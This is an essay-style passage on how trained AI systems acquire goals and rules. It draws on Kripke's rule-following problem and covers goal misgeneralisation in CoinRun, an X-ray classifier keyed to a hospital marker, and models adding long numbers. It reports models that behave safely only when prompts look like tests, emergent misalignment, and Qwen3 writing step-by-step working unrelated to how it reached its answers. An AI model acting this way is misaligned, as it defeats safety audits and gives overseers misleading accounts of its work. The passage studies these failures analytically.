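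Cappelen and Dever conclude that we have to look outside the network, for example at its causal history. The same untrained network could have become a judge of credit risk or a guide to people's favourite films, if its trainers had given it other data. For a trained system, there are at least six places where we could look for the standard:

- the designers' intention, or what the people who commissioned and trained the system wanted it to do
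- a specification, such as a contract with a customer or the documents in which some AI companies describe how their chatbots should behave
- the labels, which are the answers that people attached to the training cases
- the score used in training, which measures how good or bad each response was
- the selected function, or the effect for which training kept the parameters as they are
- the users' expectations

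### Selected functions

A selected function is an attractive standard because it doesn't depend on what anybody wants or has written down. Burgess doubts that there can be selected functions. Animals with hearts that move blood efficiently tend to survive and reproduce, but he thinks this shows only what hearts do, and that they would have a purpose only if someone had designed them.

Ruth Millikan disagrees. In *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox* (1990), she uses her theory of functions to answer Kripke's sceptic. She holds that a thing's function is, roughly, the effect that explains why things of its kind have survived and multiplied. Hearts pump blood and make a noise, but only the pumping helps to explain why there are still hearts. So a heart malfunctions if it fails to pump, but not if it pumps well in silence. A thing can also have a function it rarely achieves.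 The function of a sperm's tail is to propel it to an egg, even though very few sperm reach one.

Millikan's example of an unwritten rule is the way a male hoverfly intercepts a passing female. He turns through an angle that depends on how fast her image moves across his eye. A rival rule could agree with this one at every speed his ancestors encountered but require something different at a speed they never encountered. His ancestors conformed to both rules. But Millikan holds that the male is supposed to conform to the first, because it explains how his ancestors caught females, and the rival rule's extra clause adds nothing to that explanation.

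According to Feser, Buechner objects that for any program natural selection might have given us, there is another with equal survival value, so the biological facts don't decide between them. Millikan has a good reply when the other program differs only by a clause that never made a difference. Replying is harder when both descriptions seem to belong in the explanation. A male hoverfly chases females, but he also darts after other small things that fly past. His ancestors found mates by chasing small moving objects, so we could say he is supposed to chase small moving objects. Millikan's theory favours catching females, since chasing anything else left no descendants. On this theory, an adding machine that had fallen from the sky would have no function, because it would have no history.

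Trained systems have a history that in some ways resembles selection. In the toy program that adds 2 to numbers below 1000, training moved the parameter b towards 2 because values closer to 2 gave better scores. So adding 2 explains why b has its present value, much as pumping explains why there are hearts. The parameter c never affected a score. If we follow Millikan's reasoning about the hoverfly, b is there to add 2, with no exception for numbers from 1000 on, and c interferes when the program responds to 1000 with 1004. The program then fails to meet a standard that we found without asking the trainer.

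Natural selection, however, needs a population whose members vary and leave different numbers of offspring, and the toy program had no competitors. At each step, calculus showed which way to move b, without anyone trying the alternatives. If functions require competition between copies, nothing in the program has a function. But Millikan's basic idea is that a thing with a function exists now because of what its predecessors did, and b meets that condition, since each of its values depends on how the previous one scored. Other kinds of training are closer to selection. When people grade several responses from one system and the adjustment favours the best of them, the responses compete. Whole systems also compete when a company trains five and releases the one that does best in tests.

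It seems fair, then, to say that training can give a system selected functions, at least in a loose sense. The greater difficulty is that training selects for a good score, which the trainer chose as a means to something else, and a system can score well without doing what the trainer wanted.

### A thousand X-rays

Suppose a company trains a classifier to find pneumonia in chest X-rays. It uses 1,000 images from two hospitals, which doctors have labelled "pneumonia" or "clear". Later tests on the patients show that 300 had pneumonia and that 30 of the labels were wrong. One of the hospitals treats most of the serious cases, and its technicians put a small metal marker in the corner of every image. The classifier has learned to respond "pneumonia" when the marker is there and "clear" when it is not.

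| | Marker: the classifier responds "pneumonia" | No marker: the classifier responds "clear" |
|---|---|---|
| Patient had pneumonia | 270, of which 5 labelled "clear" | 30, of which 10 labelled "clear" |
| Patient did not have pneumonia | 40, of which 10 labelled "pneumonia" | 660, of which 5 labelled "pneumonia" |

The designers wanted the classifier to find pneumonia. By that standard it made 70 errors, because it missed 30 patients and raised 40 false alarms.

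The classifier made only 60 errors when judged by the labels. On 20 of the mislabelled images, it made the same mistake as the doctors, so its responses count as correct under the labels. On the other 10, it was right about the patient but counts as wrong under the labels. The disagreements in the four boxes add up to 5 + 20 + 30 + 5 = 60.

The score can weight these 60 errors unequally. Suppose the company thinks missing pneumonia is worse than raising a false alarm, so it sets a penalty of 5 for responding "clear" to an image labelled "pneumonia" and 1 for the opposite error. The classifier gets 25 × 5 + 35 × 1 = 160 penalty points. A perfect diagnostician, right about all 1,000 patients, would get 15 × 5 + 15 × 1 = 90 because of the wrong labels. A system that had memorised every label, including the wrong ones, would get zero.

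To apply the remaining standards, suppose that the company's contract with the hospitals includes a specification that requires the response "unreadable" for blurred images. The 660 images in the bottom right-hand box include 20 blurred ones, and the classifier called all 20 "clear". The doctors who use the classifier have never read the contract, and they take "clear" to mean that nothing is wrong with the lungs. Another 25 of the 660 images show a tumour.

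| Source of the standard | What it requires | Errors in 1,000 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Designers' intention | Find pneumonia | 70 |
| Specification | Find pneumonia, and respond "unreadable" to blurred images | 90 |
| Labels | Match the label | 60 |
| Score | Match the label, above all where it is "pneumonia" | The same 60, with a penalty of 160 |
| Selected function | Match the label, or respond to the marker | 60, or none |
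| Users' expectations | Find pneumonia, and say "clear" only of healthy lungs | 95 |

As with the toy program, the responses are the same in every row, and the number of errors depends on the standard.

There is only a weak case for treating the labels as the ultimate standard of correctness for the classifier. If the company discovers that a label is wrong, it will correct the label and not the patient's diagnosis, so the labels were evidence of what the designers wanted. The labels also don't cover the next patient's X-ray, and the score can't be calculated without one. Defining the right response as the label the doctors would have given would base the standard on the doctors' dispositions, including the disposition to make mistakes that produced the 30 wrong labels.

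The selected function has the same problem. Training kept the marker-reading because it led to responses that matched the labels. Millikan's treatment of the hoverfly suggests that the classifier's function is to match labels rather than simply to respond to the marker, because the marker improved the score only where it agreed with a label, just as chasing small objects helped the hoverfly's ancestors only when the object was a female. If the function were simply to respond to the marker, the classifier would have made no errors. Matching labels also fits the training better than finding pneumonia does. The two differ only on the 30 mislabelled images, and on each of those, training rewarded agreement with the label. The selected function therefore conflicts with the designers' aim on exactly the images where an independent standard would have been useful.

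For most purposes the designers' intention is the best standard for judging such a system, and it is what people usually have in mind when they say the system has failed. But appealing to that intention doesn't answer Kripke's sceptic, who can ask what makes it true that the designers meant pneumonia and not some variant that differs in cases nobody has seen. The standard for the machine is only as definite as what the designers meant. Which goal the classifier learned from the images is a separate question.

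### Right answers from the wrong part of the picture

Buda and colleagues propose a classification of errors for trained systems that covers more than wrong responses. Errors of design are flaws in the training sample or the training program, such as the 30 wrong labels. Errors of prediction are mismatches between the system's response and the truth, so the classifier made 70 of them. An error of justification occurs when the system reaches the right response in the wrong way. Their example is a real classifier that sorted pictures of wolves and dogs. Many of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow, and its developers discovered that it was relying on the background by using a technique that shows which parts of a picture affect a response.

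By this classification, the other 930 responses to the X-rays are errors too, since the classifier got them right by reading the marker. If it seems odd to count a correct diagnosis as an error, we could say instead that those 930 responses are fine and the fault lies in how the classifier would respond to other images. If the first hospital stopped using markers, the classifier would call all 1,000 patients clear, including the 300 with pneumonia. Put this way, an error of justification is a fact about p together with the designers' standard, and we needn't suppose that the classifier has reasons. But the company would have had no warning of the fault from the 930 correct responses.

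Buda and colleagues add two kinds of error, distinguished by whose standard applies. An implementation miscomputation is a failure to carry out the designers' intentions. An instruction miscomputation is an output that conflicts with what a user asked for or knows. When they asked an image generator for "a person holding a knife", it drew cartoon characters with wooden spoons. They attribute this to automatic measures against violent or biased images. If they are right, the spoons went against the user's instruction because of a deliberate design choice. However, they also count the cartoon style and the lack of women as implementation failures.

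Users do not always have to defer to the specification, either. In 2000 a retired man in Japan, Tatsuo Horiuchi, took up painting with the drawing tools in the spreadsheet program Excel. No specification mentioned or prohibited this use, and the makers of Excel later improved the tools and promoted the practice. Buda and colleagues therefore count a use as a miscomputation only if the specification explicitly rules it out. This is sensible for a spreadsheet, where a new use may harm nobody, but nobody ruled out the doctors' reading of "clear" either, and it could delay a tumour patient's treatment by months.

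Buechner raised a related question about ordinary computers in *Does Kripke's Argument Against Functionalism Undermine the Standard View* (2018), but left it open. If users can stipulate which function a machine computes, which user gets to do it, and what does that person have to know? In the X-ray case, the answer determines who has to do something about the 25 tumours. If the doctors' expectations set the standard, the company has to build a different classifier, whereas if the designers' intention sets it, somebody has to tell the doctors what "clear" means.

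## Which goal a set of examples teaches

The X-ray classifier could learn to read a marker because there was more than one way to score well on its images. In small cases we can count the ways. Suppose a company trains a program to work the barrier of its staff car park. For each car, the program receives four yes-or-no features: whether the car has a permit, whether it is a weekday, whether the driver has booked a space, and whether the car is electric. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible inputs. A rule assigns "open" or "stay shut" to every input, so there are 2^16 = 65,536 possible rules.

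Each new label halves the number of rules that fit. Once the company has labelled ten different inputs, 2^6 = 64 rules still fit, one for each way of labelling the remaining six. For each of those six inputs, 32 of the rules open the barrier and 32 keep it shut, so the ten examples alone give no reason to expect one response over the other.

A learner can go beyond its examples only if it prefers some candidate rules to others, and engineers call such built-in preferences inductive biases. Suppose the company wants the barrier to open for any car with a permit on weekdays, but at weekends only if the driver has also booked. The simpler rule "open for any car with a permit" gives a different answer on just two of the 16 inputs, the electric and non-electric cars that have a permit but no booking at the weekend. If both are among the six inputs without labels, both rules fit the examples. A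 learner that prefers rules with fewer conditions will then choose the simpler one, and the barrier will open at weekends for permit holders who haven't booked. The preference is still reasonable, because it also steers the learner away from dozens of rules that make arbitrary exceptions for single inputs.

When several rules fit the examples, which one a neural network learns depends on how its units connect, where its parameters start and how training adjusts them, rather than on a written list of preferences. In the toy program that added 2, the parameter c kept its starting value because no example affected it. Lewis's ranking of natural properties was also a tie-breaker, but he took it to be a fact about the world, whereas a learner's tie-breaker depends on the learner and may favour a rule that nobody intended.

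### When the simpler rule wins

Labelling a few Sunday cars may not be enough to fix the car park example, according to Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) in *You Are What You Eat*. They describe the familiar problem that many settings of a network's parameters can score equally well in training but respond differently elsewhere. They also argue that training can favour a simple solution over the intended one even when the intended one fits the examples better.

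Their argument uses a result about Bayesian learning, which starts with some degree of confidence in every parameter setting and moves it towards the settings that fit the data. Let n be the number of examples, and let a be the extra penalty per example that the simple solution incurs by being less accurate. Let k be the difference in complexity between the two solutions. Complexity here is roughly a matter of how precisely the parameters have to be set, so a simple solution still works if they shift a little. Leaving out smaller terms, the learner favours the simple solution as long as

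a × n < k × log n.

The penalty for inaccuracy grows in proportion to the number of examples, but the advantage of simplicity grows only with the logarithm of that number. Say a is 0.01 and k is 5. With 1,000 examples, the penalty is 10 and the advantage about 35, so the simple solution wins. With 10,000, the penalty is 100 and the advantage about 46, so the accurate one wins. The accurate solution starts to win at about 4,170 examples. A company with only 2,000 could label all of them correctly, including the rare Sunday cars, and still get the crude rule.

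Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues worry that training may give up some accuracy for simplicity, because human values are full of exceptions and subtle distinctions, and a shortcut that handles most cases is likely to be simpler. Engineers make the same trade when they shrink finished systems to run on phones.

The result concerns Bayesian learning, but real networks adjust their parameters step by step. The main evidence that the two behave alike is an experiment with small networks that learned to fit straight-line relationships. Training first brought them close to a simple solution and later moved them to a more complex one. But the simple solution worked on new problems, while the complex one had memorised the training data. A preference for simplicity does harm only when an unintended rule is simpler than the intended one, as in the car park.

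### Reading a goal off behaviour

A goal leaves more undecided than a rule does. The barrier rule specifies what to do with each car, but someone who wants plain bread has to work out how to get it, and may do that badly. So we also have to judge how competent the person is when we infer their goal from their behaviour.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examined this problem for programs that try to learn what people want by watching what they do. They represent a person's goal as a reward R, which gives a number to each action in each situation. A planner F turns rewards into behaviour. It includes all the person's skills, biases and blunders. If p is the full mapping from situations to actions, as before, then

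F(R) = p.

The observer knows all of p, including what the person would do in situations that never arise, and has to recover F and R from it. Watching for longer can't help, because the observer can already predict everything the person would do.

The first result is that any reward fits any behaviour. For any reward R, there is a planner that ignores rewards and always produces the behaviour p. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a preference for simple explanations doesn't exclude this planner, although most people would dismiss it as a trick and expect such a preference to exclude it.

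They measure the simplicity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that describes them both. Any pair that fits has to contain enough information to generate p, since applying F to R does just that. So no pair can be much simpler than p itself. Several absurd pairs come very close to this minimum, because we can build them from p with a few extra lines of code. Consider again the man who buys a plain loaf every Friday:

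| What he wants | How he chooses |
|---|---|
| Nothing at all (every action has reward 0) | He does what p says, whatever the rewards |
| To do exactly what he does (reward 1 for the action in p, 0 for any other) | He takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| To do anything else (the same rewards with a minus sign) | He takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |

Each row predicts every purchase he will ever make, and every purchase he would make in other circumstances.

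The sensible explanation, that he likes plain bread and is fairly good at getting it, has an opposite that is almost as simple. For any planner F, define a perverse planner −F that treats each reward as F would treat its negative, so that (−F)(R) = F(−R). Then

(−F)(−R) = F(−(−R)) = F(R) = p.

A planner that perfectly maximizes reward R behaves identically to one that perfectly minimizes reward −R. Under the second description, the man detests plain bread and always chooses what he detests. This description is longer than the first by little more than two minus signs, so we can't use simplicity to choose between them.

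The length of a program depends on the programming language, so somebody could design a language in which the sensible pair has the shortest description. Armstrong and Mindermann admit this, but reply that any reasonable language can briefly express a minus sign or a search for the highest reward. They also argue, without claiming a proof, that the sensible pair is more complex than the absurd ones because it has to record how strongly each bias affects each decision. In one experiment, for example, people's willingness to pay for goods varied with the last digits of their social security numbers, and it varied more for chocolate than for wine.

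The mistake could be harmful if a machine acts on what it has inferred. The machine's regret is the difference between the best reward it could have achieved and the reward it does achieve. If we assume nothing about the planner, then whatever the machine does, some reward function fits the person's behaviour and gives the machine at least half the greatest possible regret.

Kripke's error objection has the same structure. Smith, who never carries, may want to give the sum and have a faulty planner, or she may want to give the result of adding without carrying and have a perfect one. Her behaviour is F(R) in both cases. The simple dispositional account amounts to choosing the second row of the table, on which she always achieves her goal. Her regret is then zero in every situation, so she can't make a mistake, which was Boghossian's complaint. Kripke denied that her dispositions settle what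 she means, and Armstrong and Mindermann prove that behaviour doesn't settle an agent's goals, even for an observer who prefers simple explanations.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions", assumptions about the reward or the planner that observation alone can't supply. We make them all the time, such as when we assume that people usually choose what they like, or that someone who swears after pressing a button didn't mean to press it. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share many of these assumptions, because people often agree about who is being irrational. They compare their result to Hume's claim that conclusions about what ought to be don't follow from facts about what is alone.

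With these assumptions, an observer can say that Smith has made a mistake, but this doesn't explain what makes the assumptions true. If there is a fact about what Smith wants, the assumptions are hypotheses about it and could be wrong about an unusual person. Otherwise, they are a convention for describing her. The theorem is compatible with both views because it concerns only what an observer can infer from behaviour.

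Further evidence about what someone wants might come from how they reach their decisions. Suppose Alice is playing poker and holds a full house that only four tens would beat. Bob bets as though he has them, and she calls. She may want the money and be relying on the odds, or she may be in love with Bob, want him to win, and trust his confidence. If we could read her thoughts as a program, we might find that it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when the chance is above a half. Or we might find that it estimates the chance from Bob's manner and calls when it is below a half. Either finding would settle which she wants, provided that we knew which of her internal states stood for the cards and which for Bob's manner, but the sceptic would then ask how we knew that.

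### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and runs and jumps past obstacles and enemies. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced it to test whether a system trained on some levels could play new ones. In the paper's words, the goal is to "collect the single coin that lies at the end of the level". The coin was the only source of reward.

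That description fits two goals, getting the coin and getting to the end. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) separated them in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they moved it to random places in new levels, the agent still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end.

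They called this goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its abilities in new conditions but pursues a different goal from the one its trainers intended. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes it from goal misspecification, in which the trainers reward the wrong thing. In one experiment, people's feedback on a system's answers made it better at convincing them that it was right, but no more accurate. In CoinRun, however, the reward was correct, because the system earned nothing for reaching the end without the coin.

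The moved coin often lay in the agent's path, so the agent picked up many coins by accident. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023) compared a trained agent with a program that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right. The trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and the random program in 55.50%. The agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at staying alive. In one level, with the coin in plain view behind it, the agent ended up jumping against the right-hand wall.

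Langosco and colleagues found that the agent did much better if just 2% of its training levels had a randomly placed coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports another replication, in which the coin's position varied across the last fifth of each training level, and the agent then went for coins anywhere. Small amounts of variety don't always work so well. When Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the top right-hand corner of a maze, it kept using the corner as a guide until they scattered the cheese over quite a large region.

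Trainers who know which two goals they have confused can add examples that separate them. This is harder when nobody has noticed the confusion. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) selects training levels by how far the agent falls short of the best possible result, which can lead to more training on rare levels that separate the goals. But those levels must still be among the ones available to select.

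### The wrong goal or the right goal badly

Several pairs of planner and reward fit what the CoinRun agent did in the first tests equally well. The agent may want to reach the end and be good at it. It may want the coin but be unable to recognise one away from a wall, or it may expect coins to be at the end and never update that expectation.

Further experiments can count against some pairs. Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. An agent seeking the wall should have stopped there or come back. Theirs kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall, so "move right" describes it better than "go to the wall". They also examined the critic, a part of the system that estimates future reward and guides the training of the part that acts. Its estimates were highest just before the wall, and having a coin in view made no noticeable difference. Since the acting part kept going past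 the place the critic rated highest, "the agent's goal" may not name a single thing inside the agent.

Langosco and colleagues also used a calculation to distinguish a wrong goal from poor ability in a small grid world. They compared how probable a system's path would be if it were heading for some square with how probable the path would be if it were following a fixed set of moves with no goal. A system that went efficiently to the square where its goal used to be had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed. For one that had memorised a route and got lost from a new starting point, the probability was 0.07. These results fit our ordinary judgement well, but they rely on the normative assumption that a goal-directed system mostly moves in ways that serve its goal. Without that assumption, the first system could be a perverse planner that was trying to flee the square and failing every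 time.

The line between goals and abilities also isn't sharp. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that an agent needs ability to judge whether a target is worth pursuing, because it has to know whether and how it can reach the target. An agent that judges targets badly will end up with poor goals.

Still, the evidence favours saying that the CoinRun agent competently pursues the wrong goal. If its goal is to move right, we would expect it to pass the coin and go through the wall. If it is instead seeking the coin but doing so badly, each of these behaviours needs a separate explanation. The agent also shows no sign of treating its behaviour as a mistake. It doesn't turn back for the coin when it is at the wall, whereas Smith crosses out her 28 when the marbles show that it is wrong. On either description, though, the agent has gone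 wrong by the designers' standard, and they need to choose between the descriptions mainly to decide how to retrain it.

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) doubt that there is a fact about which goal a system has. They ask whether a mouse that heads for cheese wants that particular piece, any cheese, the protein in it or an end to its hunger, and whether it would still go if it could eat the cheese only later. Any goal we name has more specific versions, and they conclude that a measure of goal-directedness measures only how well our model fits the system. They may be right about the finest distinctions, but "coin" and "right" predict different behaviour and have been tested against each other, so the choice between them isn't a matter of taste.

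Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that small maze agents make largely predictable choices in situations that their training never covered. They trained 108 agents to reach an object of a certain shape and colour, such as a red cross, and then trained most of them again with another object. They then tested each agent in mazes containing two objects, with 100 attempts at each of the 276 possible pairings of 24 objects. For each agent, they rated the objects much as chess players are rated, and used the ratings to predict choices that had not been used to calculate them. The ratings correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 89.73% of pairings. Goals from the first round of training persisted after the second, even when they no longer earned any reward.

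It is hard to guess which feature an agent will favour. Shape usually influenced Brown and Young's agents more than colour did. But when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line and then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89% of the time. The agents in both studies learned from pictures of mazes, and the training examples were consistent with either feature being the goal.

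Similar confusions occur in language models. *Institutional AI* (2026) recounts an early case in which DeepMind's model Gopher had learned to evaluate arithmetic expressions by asking the user for missing values. It asked a redundant question even when nothing was missing. The examples it had learned from fitted both "ask for what you need" and "ask something before you answer".

IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes an experiment in which researchers gave language models harmful and harmless requests in different writing styles. The models learned to use style as a cue, behaving safely in what looked like a test and unsafely in what looked like ordinary use. This matters because someone auditing a model may write formally while ordinary users make typos. The researchers deliberately built loopholes into the training, so the experiment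 shows that models can learn such a cue but not how often they do. The failure counts as misgeneralisation if training never scored harmful requests in the informal style, but if training rewarded answering them, the models learned what the trainers had mistakenly asked for.

Researchers have also found that further training a language model on a narrow kind of bad example, such as harmful advice, can make it misbehave much more widely. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) discusses this alongside goal misgeneralisation. The two are similar because examples of harmful advice fit both "give bad advice of this kind" and "do harm".

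### Infinitely many misaligned rules

Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, thinks that such problems make it impossible to align AI systems reliably with human values. In *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* (Scientific American, 2025), he compares two rules that a language model might have learned. One is to tell humans the truth. The other is to do so until the model gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then to lie in pursuit of its own goals. All the evidence from before that date fits both rules. The date has since passed without incident, but the same argument works with any later date. Arvan concludes that safety testing gives only an illusion of progress, and that we can make AI behave adequately only as we do with people, through policing, deterrence and social incentives.

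Arvan is right that the evidence underdetermines the rule, but the same is true of everything we know from experience. *do infinite alternatives make ai alignment impossible*, a LessWrong post that defends the argument, admits that all our observations of gravity fit infinitely many theories on which it stops in some future year. Arvan's own remedy has the same problem, since he is willing to rely on deterrence even though every observation of people obeying the law also fits the rule "obey until next March".

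The post replies that we can safely prefer simple explanations of nature but not of language models. This is partly right, because training can favour a simple rule that nobody intended, as it did in CoinRun. "Move right" was a danger there because it was simple and earned reward in every training level. But the CoinRun result doesn't support worries about rules that contain an arbitrary date. To start lying at a certain midnight, a system would have to keep track of the date and change its whole way of answering, and no example rewarded it for developing that ability. "Behave well when this looks like a test" is a more plausible rival to honesty, because tests often do look different from ordinary use and training can reward a system for noticing the difference.

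The large number of misaligned rules also doesn't show that misalignment is likely. Only one of the 64 barrier rules is the company's, but the learner doesn't choose among them at random. Even with infinitely many rivals, the intended rule could have a probability of a half, and the others a quarter, an eighth, a sixteenth and so on. We can't work out the intended rule's probability by counting rules, because it depends on the learner's preferences and examples.

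A system can be aligned even if nobody can prove that it is. Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, argues that when a system must behave well on an unlimited range of inputs, no checking procedure can have all three of these properties: it never passes a bad system, it never fails a good one, and it finishes in a reasonable time. Any two are possible together. Agarwal's example is a program that receives a number between 0 and 1 and responds "yes" if the number is above a threshold. The program counts as aligned if its threshold is at most 0.05. A program with a threshold of 0.04 is therefore aligned and one with a threshold of 0.06 isn't, but they differ only on inputs between those two numbers. A tester who tries 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9 gets the same answers from both, and so has to reject both to be sure of never passing a bad program.

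The program with the threshold of 0.04 is still aligned. Testing also leaves out information that is available inside the program, since anyone who opens it and reads the threshold can tell which one they have. A system with billions of parameters that affect one another is far harder to read, and Agarwal's other theorem concerns how much computation reading it could take. But an argument about test answers doesn't show that evidence from inside a system is worthless, because that is a different kind of evidence.

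The conclusion of Kripke's sceptic would undermine Arvan's argument, though it may seem to support it. If it were indeterminate whether a model had learned to tell the truth or to tell it until a certain date, we couldn't say that it might secretly have learned the second. We fear that the model would lie after that date, and p determines whether it would, even if nobody knows the answer. The sceptic's doubts concern which standard the model is following, so they affect whether we should call a lie its goal or its mistake, but not how likely the lie is.

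The practical risk depends on how likely a system is to meet cases where the candidate rules differ, which rule its training favoured, and how much damage a wrong response would do. We can learn a good deal about ordinary failures from testing. If a system fails on one input in a thousand, its chance of passing 3,000 tests drawn at random from real use is about 5%, so a developer whose system passes them all can be fairly confident that its failure rate is below one in a thousand. But testing the agent on 3,000 CoinRun levels with the coin at the end would not have shown what it does when the coin is somewhere else.

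Arvan's argument is strongest here. No one has put a language model in control of critical infrastructure to see how it behaves with real power over people, and nobody could do so safely. Developers can simulate such situations, but a system that can tell a simulation from the real thing may behave differently in each. Random tests of ordinary use will therefore never include the most dangerous cases.

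## How trained systems extend a rule to unfamiliar cases

Addition is convenient for studying what trained systems do in unfamiliar cases, because a tester can make the numbers longer without changing the intended rule, and an ordinary program can supply the right answer at any length. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) take Kripke's argument to show that success on a finite set of cases never establishes which rule a language model has acquired. They propose testing whether a model can form a general rule and keep applying it as the cases grow.

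### Column addition by a stated rule

In one test, the prompt states the rule for adding two numbers, so the model doesn't have to work it out. The model has to add the last digits of the two numbers and any carry, write the last digit of the total in front of its output so far, note the new carry, remove the last digits of the two numbers and repeat with what is left. For 95 + 17, it should add 5 and 7 to get 12, write 2 and carry 1. It should then add 9, 1 and the carried 1 to get 11, write 1 in front of the 2 and carry 1. With no digits left, it should put the final carry in front to get 112. The prompt asks for a record of every step as well as the sum.

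Barman and colleagues tested language models on 100 random addition problems at each number length. When the prompt stated the rule, Qwen3-32B, which has 32 billion parameters, gave the right sum for 90% of the problems with five-digit numbers and 39% of those with 35-digit numbers. Llama-3.1-70B fell from 82% to 0%. Stating the rule helped Qwen3-32B with long numbers, since it got only 26% of the 35-digit sums right when the prompt just asked for the sum. All the models in the study are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their parameters, and none has more than 70 billion parameters. They are well behind the strongest models of late 2026.

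Only 24 of Qwen3-32B's 90 correct five-digit sums came from carrying out the rule, judging by its records. Here is a typical record, for 55900 + 40560:

| Digits left to add | Correct carry and output so far | Qwen3-32B's carry and output so far |
|---|---|---|
| 55900 and 40560 | 0, nothing yet | 0, nothing yet |
| 5590 and 4056 | 0, "0" | 0, "0" |
| 559 and 405 | 0, "60" | 0, "00" |
| 55 and 40 | 1, "460" | 0, "000" |
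| 5 and 4 | 0, "6460" | 0, "0000" |
| None | 0, "96460" | 0, "00000" |

The model then added an unnecessary step with a carry of 1, so its working gives 100000, but the answer it wrote underneath was correct, 96460. Across all lengths, it removed the last digits correctly in more than 99.9% of steps but wrote the right output digit in only 14.2%. Its carry was right in 49.4%, about what it would have scored by always writing the same carry. Of its 594 correct answers, only 28 matched the result of its working.

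A teacher who received this page from a pupil would conclude that the pupil had found the sum some other way and made up the working. Qwen3-32B also seems to get its answers by some method other than the one it writes down, so its fall to 39% measures how well that method works, not how reliably the model carries out the stated rule. Barman and colleagues switched off the mode in which Qwen3 models reason at length before answering, and the records might look different with it on.

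Another of their tests separates finding a rule from applying it. The model reads a word problem, writes a formula for the answer, and then applies the formula to a problem with the same structure but new quantities. In one problem, for example, a woman sells the eggs she doesn't eat or bake with, and the formula for her income is (a − b − c) × d. Qwen3-32B wrote a correct formula for 191 of 214 problems. Of those 191, it got 181 right with ordinary quantities but only 90 when the quantities reached 13 digits.

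### Stronger models, with and without tools

In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) tested addition in models that included Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They set 100 problems for every length from 1 to 100 digits and asked for just the answer. Without tools, every model became much less accurate as the numbers grew, and most already made a noticeable number of mistakes at 20 digits. These three were among the leading models of 2025, and the figures don't carry over to the much newer leading models of late 2026.

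Gemini 2.5 Pro did far better when it could run code, because it usually wrote a short program to do the sum. It still went wrong when it didn't use the tool or miscopied the result. Giving the model a calculator makes sense for anyone who only needs correct sums, but the mapping p then describes the model and the calculator together, so high accuracy is weak evidence of what the model would do alone.

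Two kinds of mistake accounted for 87.9% of the addition errors by Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9% by GPT-5 and 92.4% by Gemini 2.5 Pro. In a misalignment error, the model shifts one number sideways, so that 555555 + 123456 starts to come out like 5555550 + 123456. In a close carry error, the model carries from a column that adds up to 9, or fails to carry from one that adds up to 10.

Some of the misalignment may come from how the models receive numbers. A language model processes text in chunks called tokens, and GPT-5's tokens hold up to three digits. A 12-digit number fills four tokens, but a 13-digit number leaves one digit over. GPT-5 was significantly more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three.

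### Laws of addition

Someone who adds by a general rule should get the same result for A + B and B + A. In *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?*, Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models for this and two other signs of a general rule. Replacing the digits with other symbols should make no difference, and accuracy should never improve as the numbers get longer. The models failed all three tests, and Yan and colleagues conclude that the models were matching patterns. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 99.81% of sums right with ordinary digits but only 7.51% with arbitrary symbols in their place.

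The failures with reversed sums are weaker evidence than they look. Some models with 7 or 8 billion parameters got one order right and the other wrong in about a fifth of 50,000 pairs. But one of them, Qwen2.5-7B, got only 83% of sums right. If its mistakes fell on the two orders independently, it would get exactly one of them right in 2 × 0.83 × 0.17, or 28%, of pairs, so random mistakes would break the commutative law just as often. Yan and colleagues also asked for each sum ten times, with some randomness in the responses. When they required the difference between the two orders to appear in all ten attempts, instead of at least five, the number of failing pairs for Qwen2.5-7B dropped from 3,961 to 151. Most of its failures were therefore not fixed habits like Smith's.

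Accuracy that falls and then recovers as numbers get longer looks more like the result of separate methods for separate lengths. Qwen2.5-7B did slightly better on 20-digit numbers than on 19-digit ones. GPT-5's accuracy also goes up and down with length, but the way digits are grouped into tokens could also explain that. A person might likewise add 12-digit numbers more reliably than 11-digit ones if the 11-digit ones had badly placed commas.

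The sharp drop in accuracy with unfamiliar symbols is the most striking of the three results. A person who can add would find such symbols slow and annoying to work with, but could manage with paper and time. Some models did much better when they had been trained to reason at length. A 70-billion-parameter Llama with this training added the symbols in individual columns correctly 43% of the time, compared with less than 1% for an ordinary Llama of the same size.

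### Adding badly or doing something else

A model that gives wrong sums for 35-digit numbers may be adding badly, or it may be using a method that agrees with addition only on shorter numbers. As in the error objection to the dispositional account, the model's responses fit both descriptions if we can choose the rule after seeing the mistakes. The pattern of mistakes can still make one description much more plausible.

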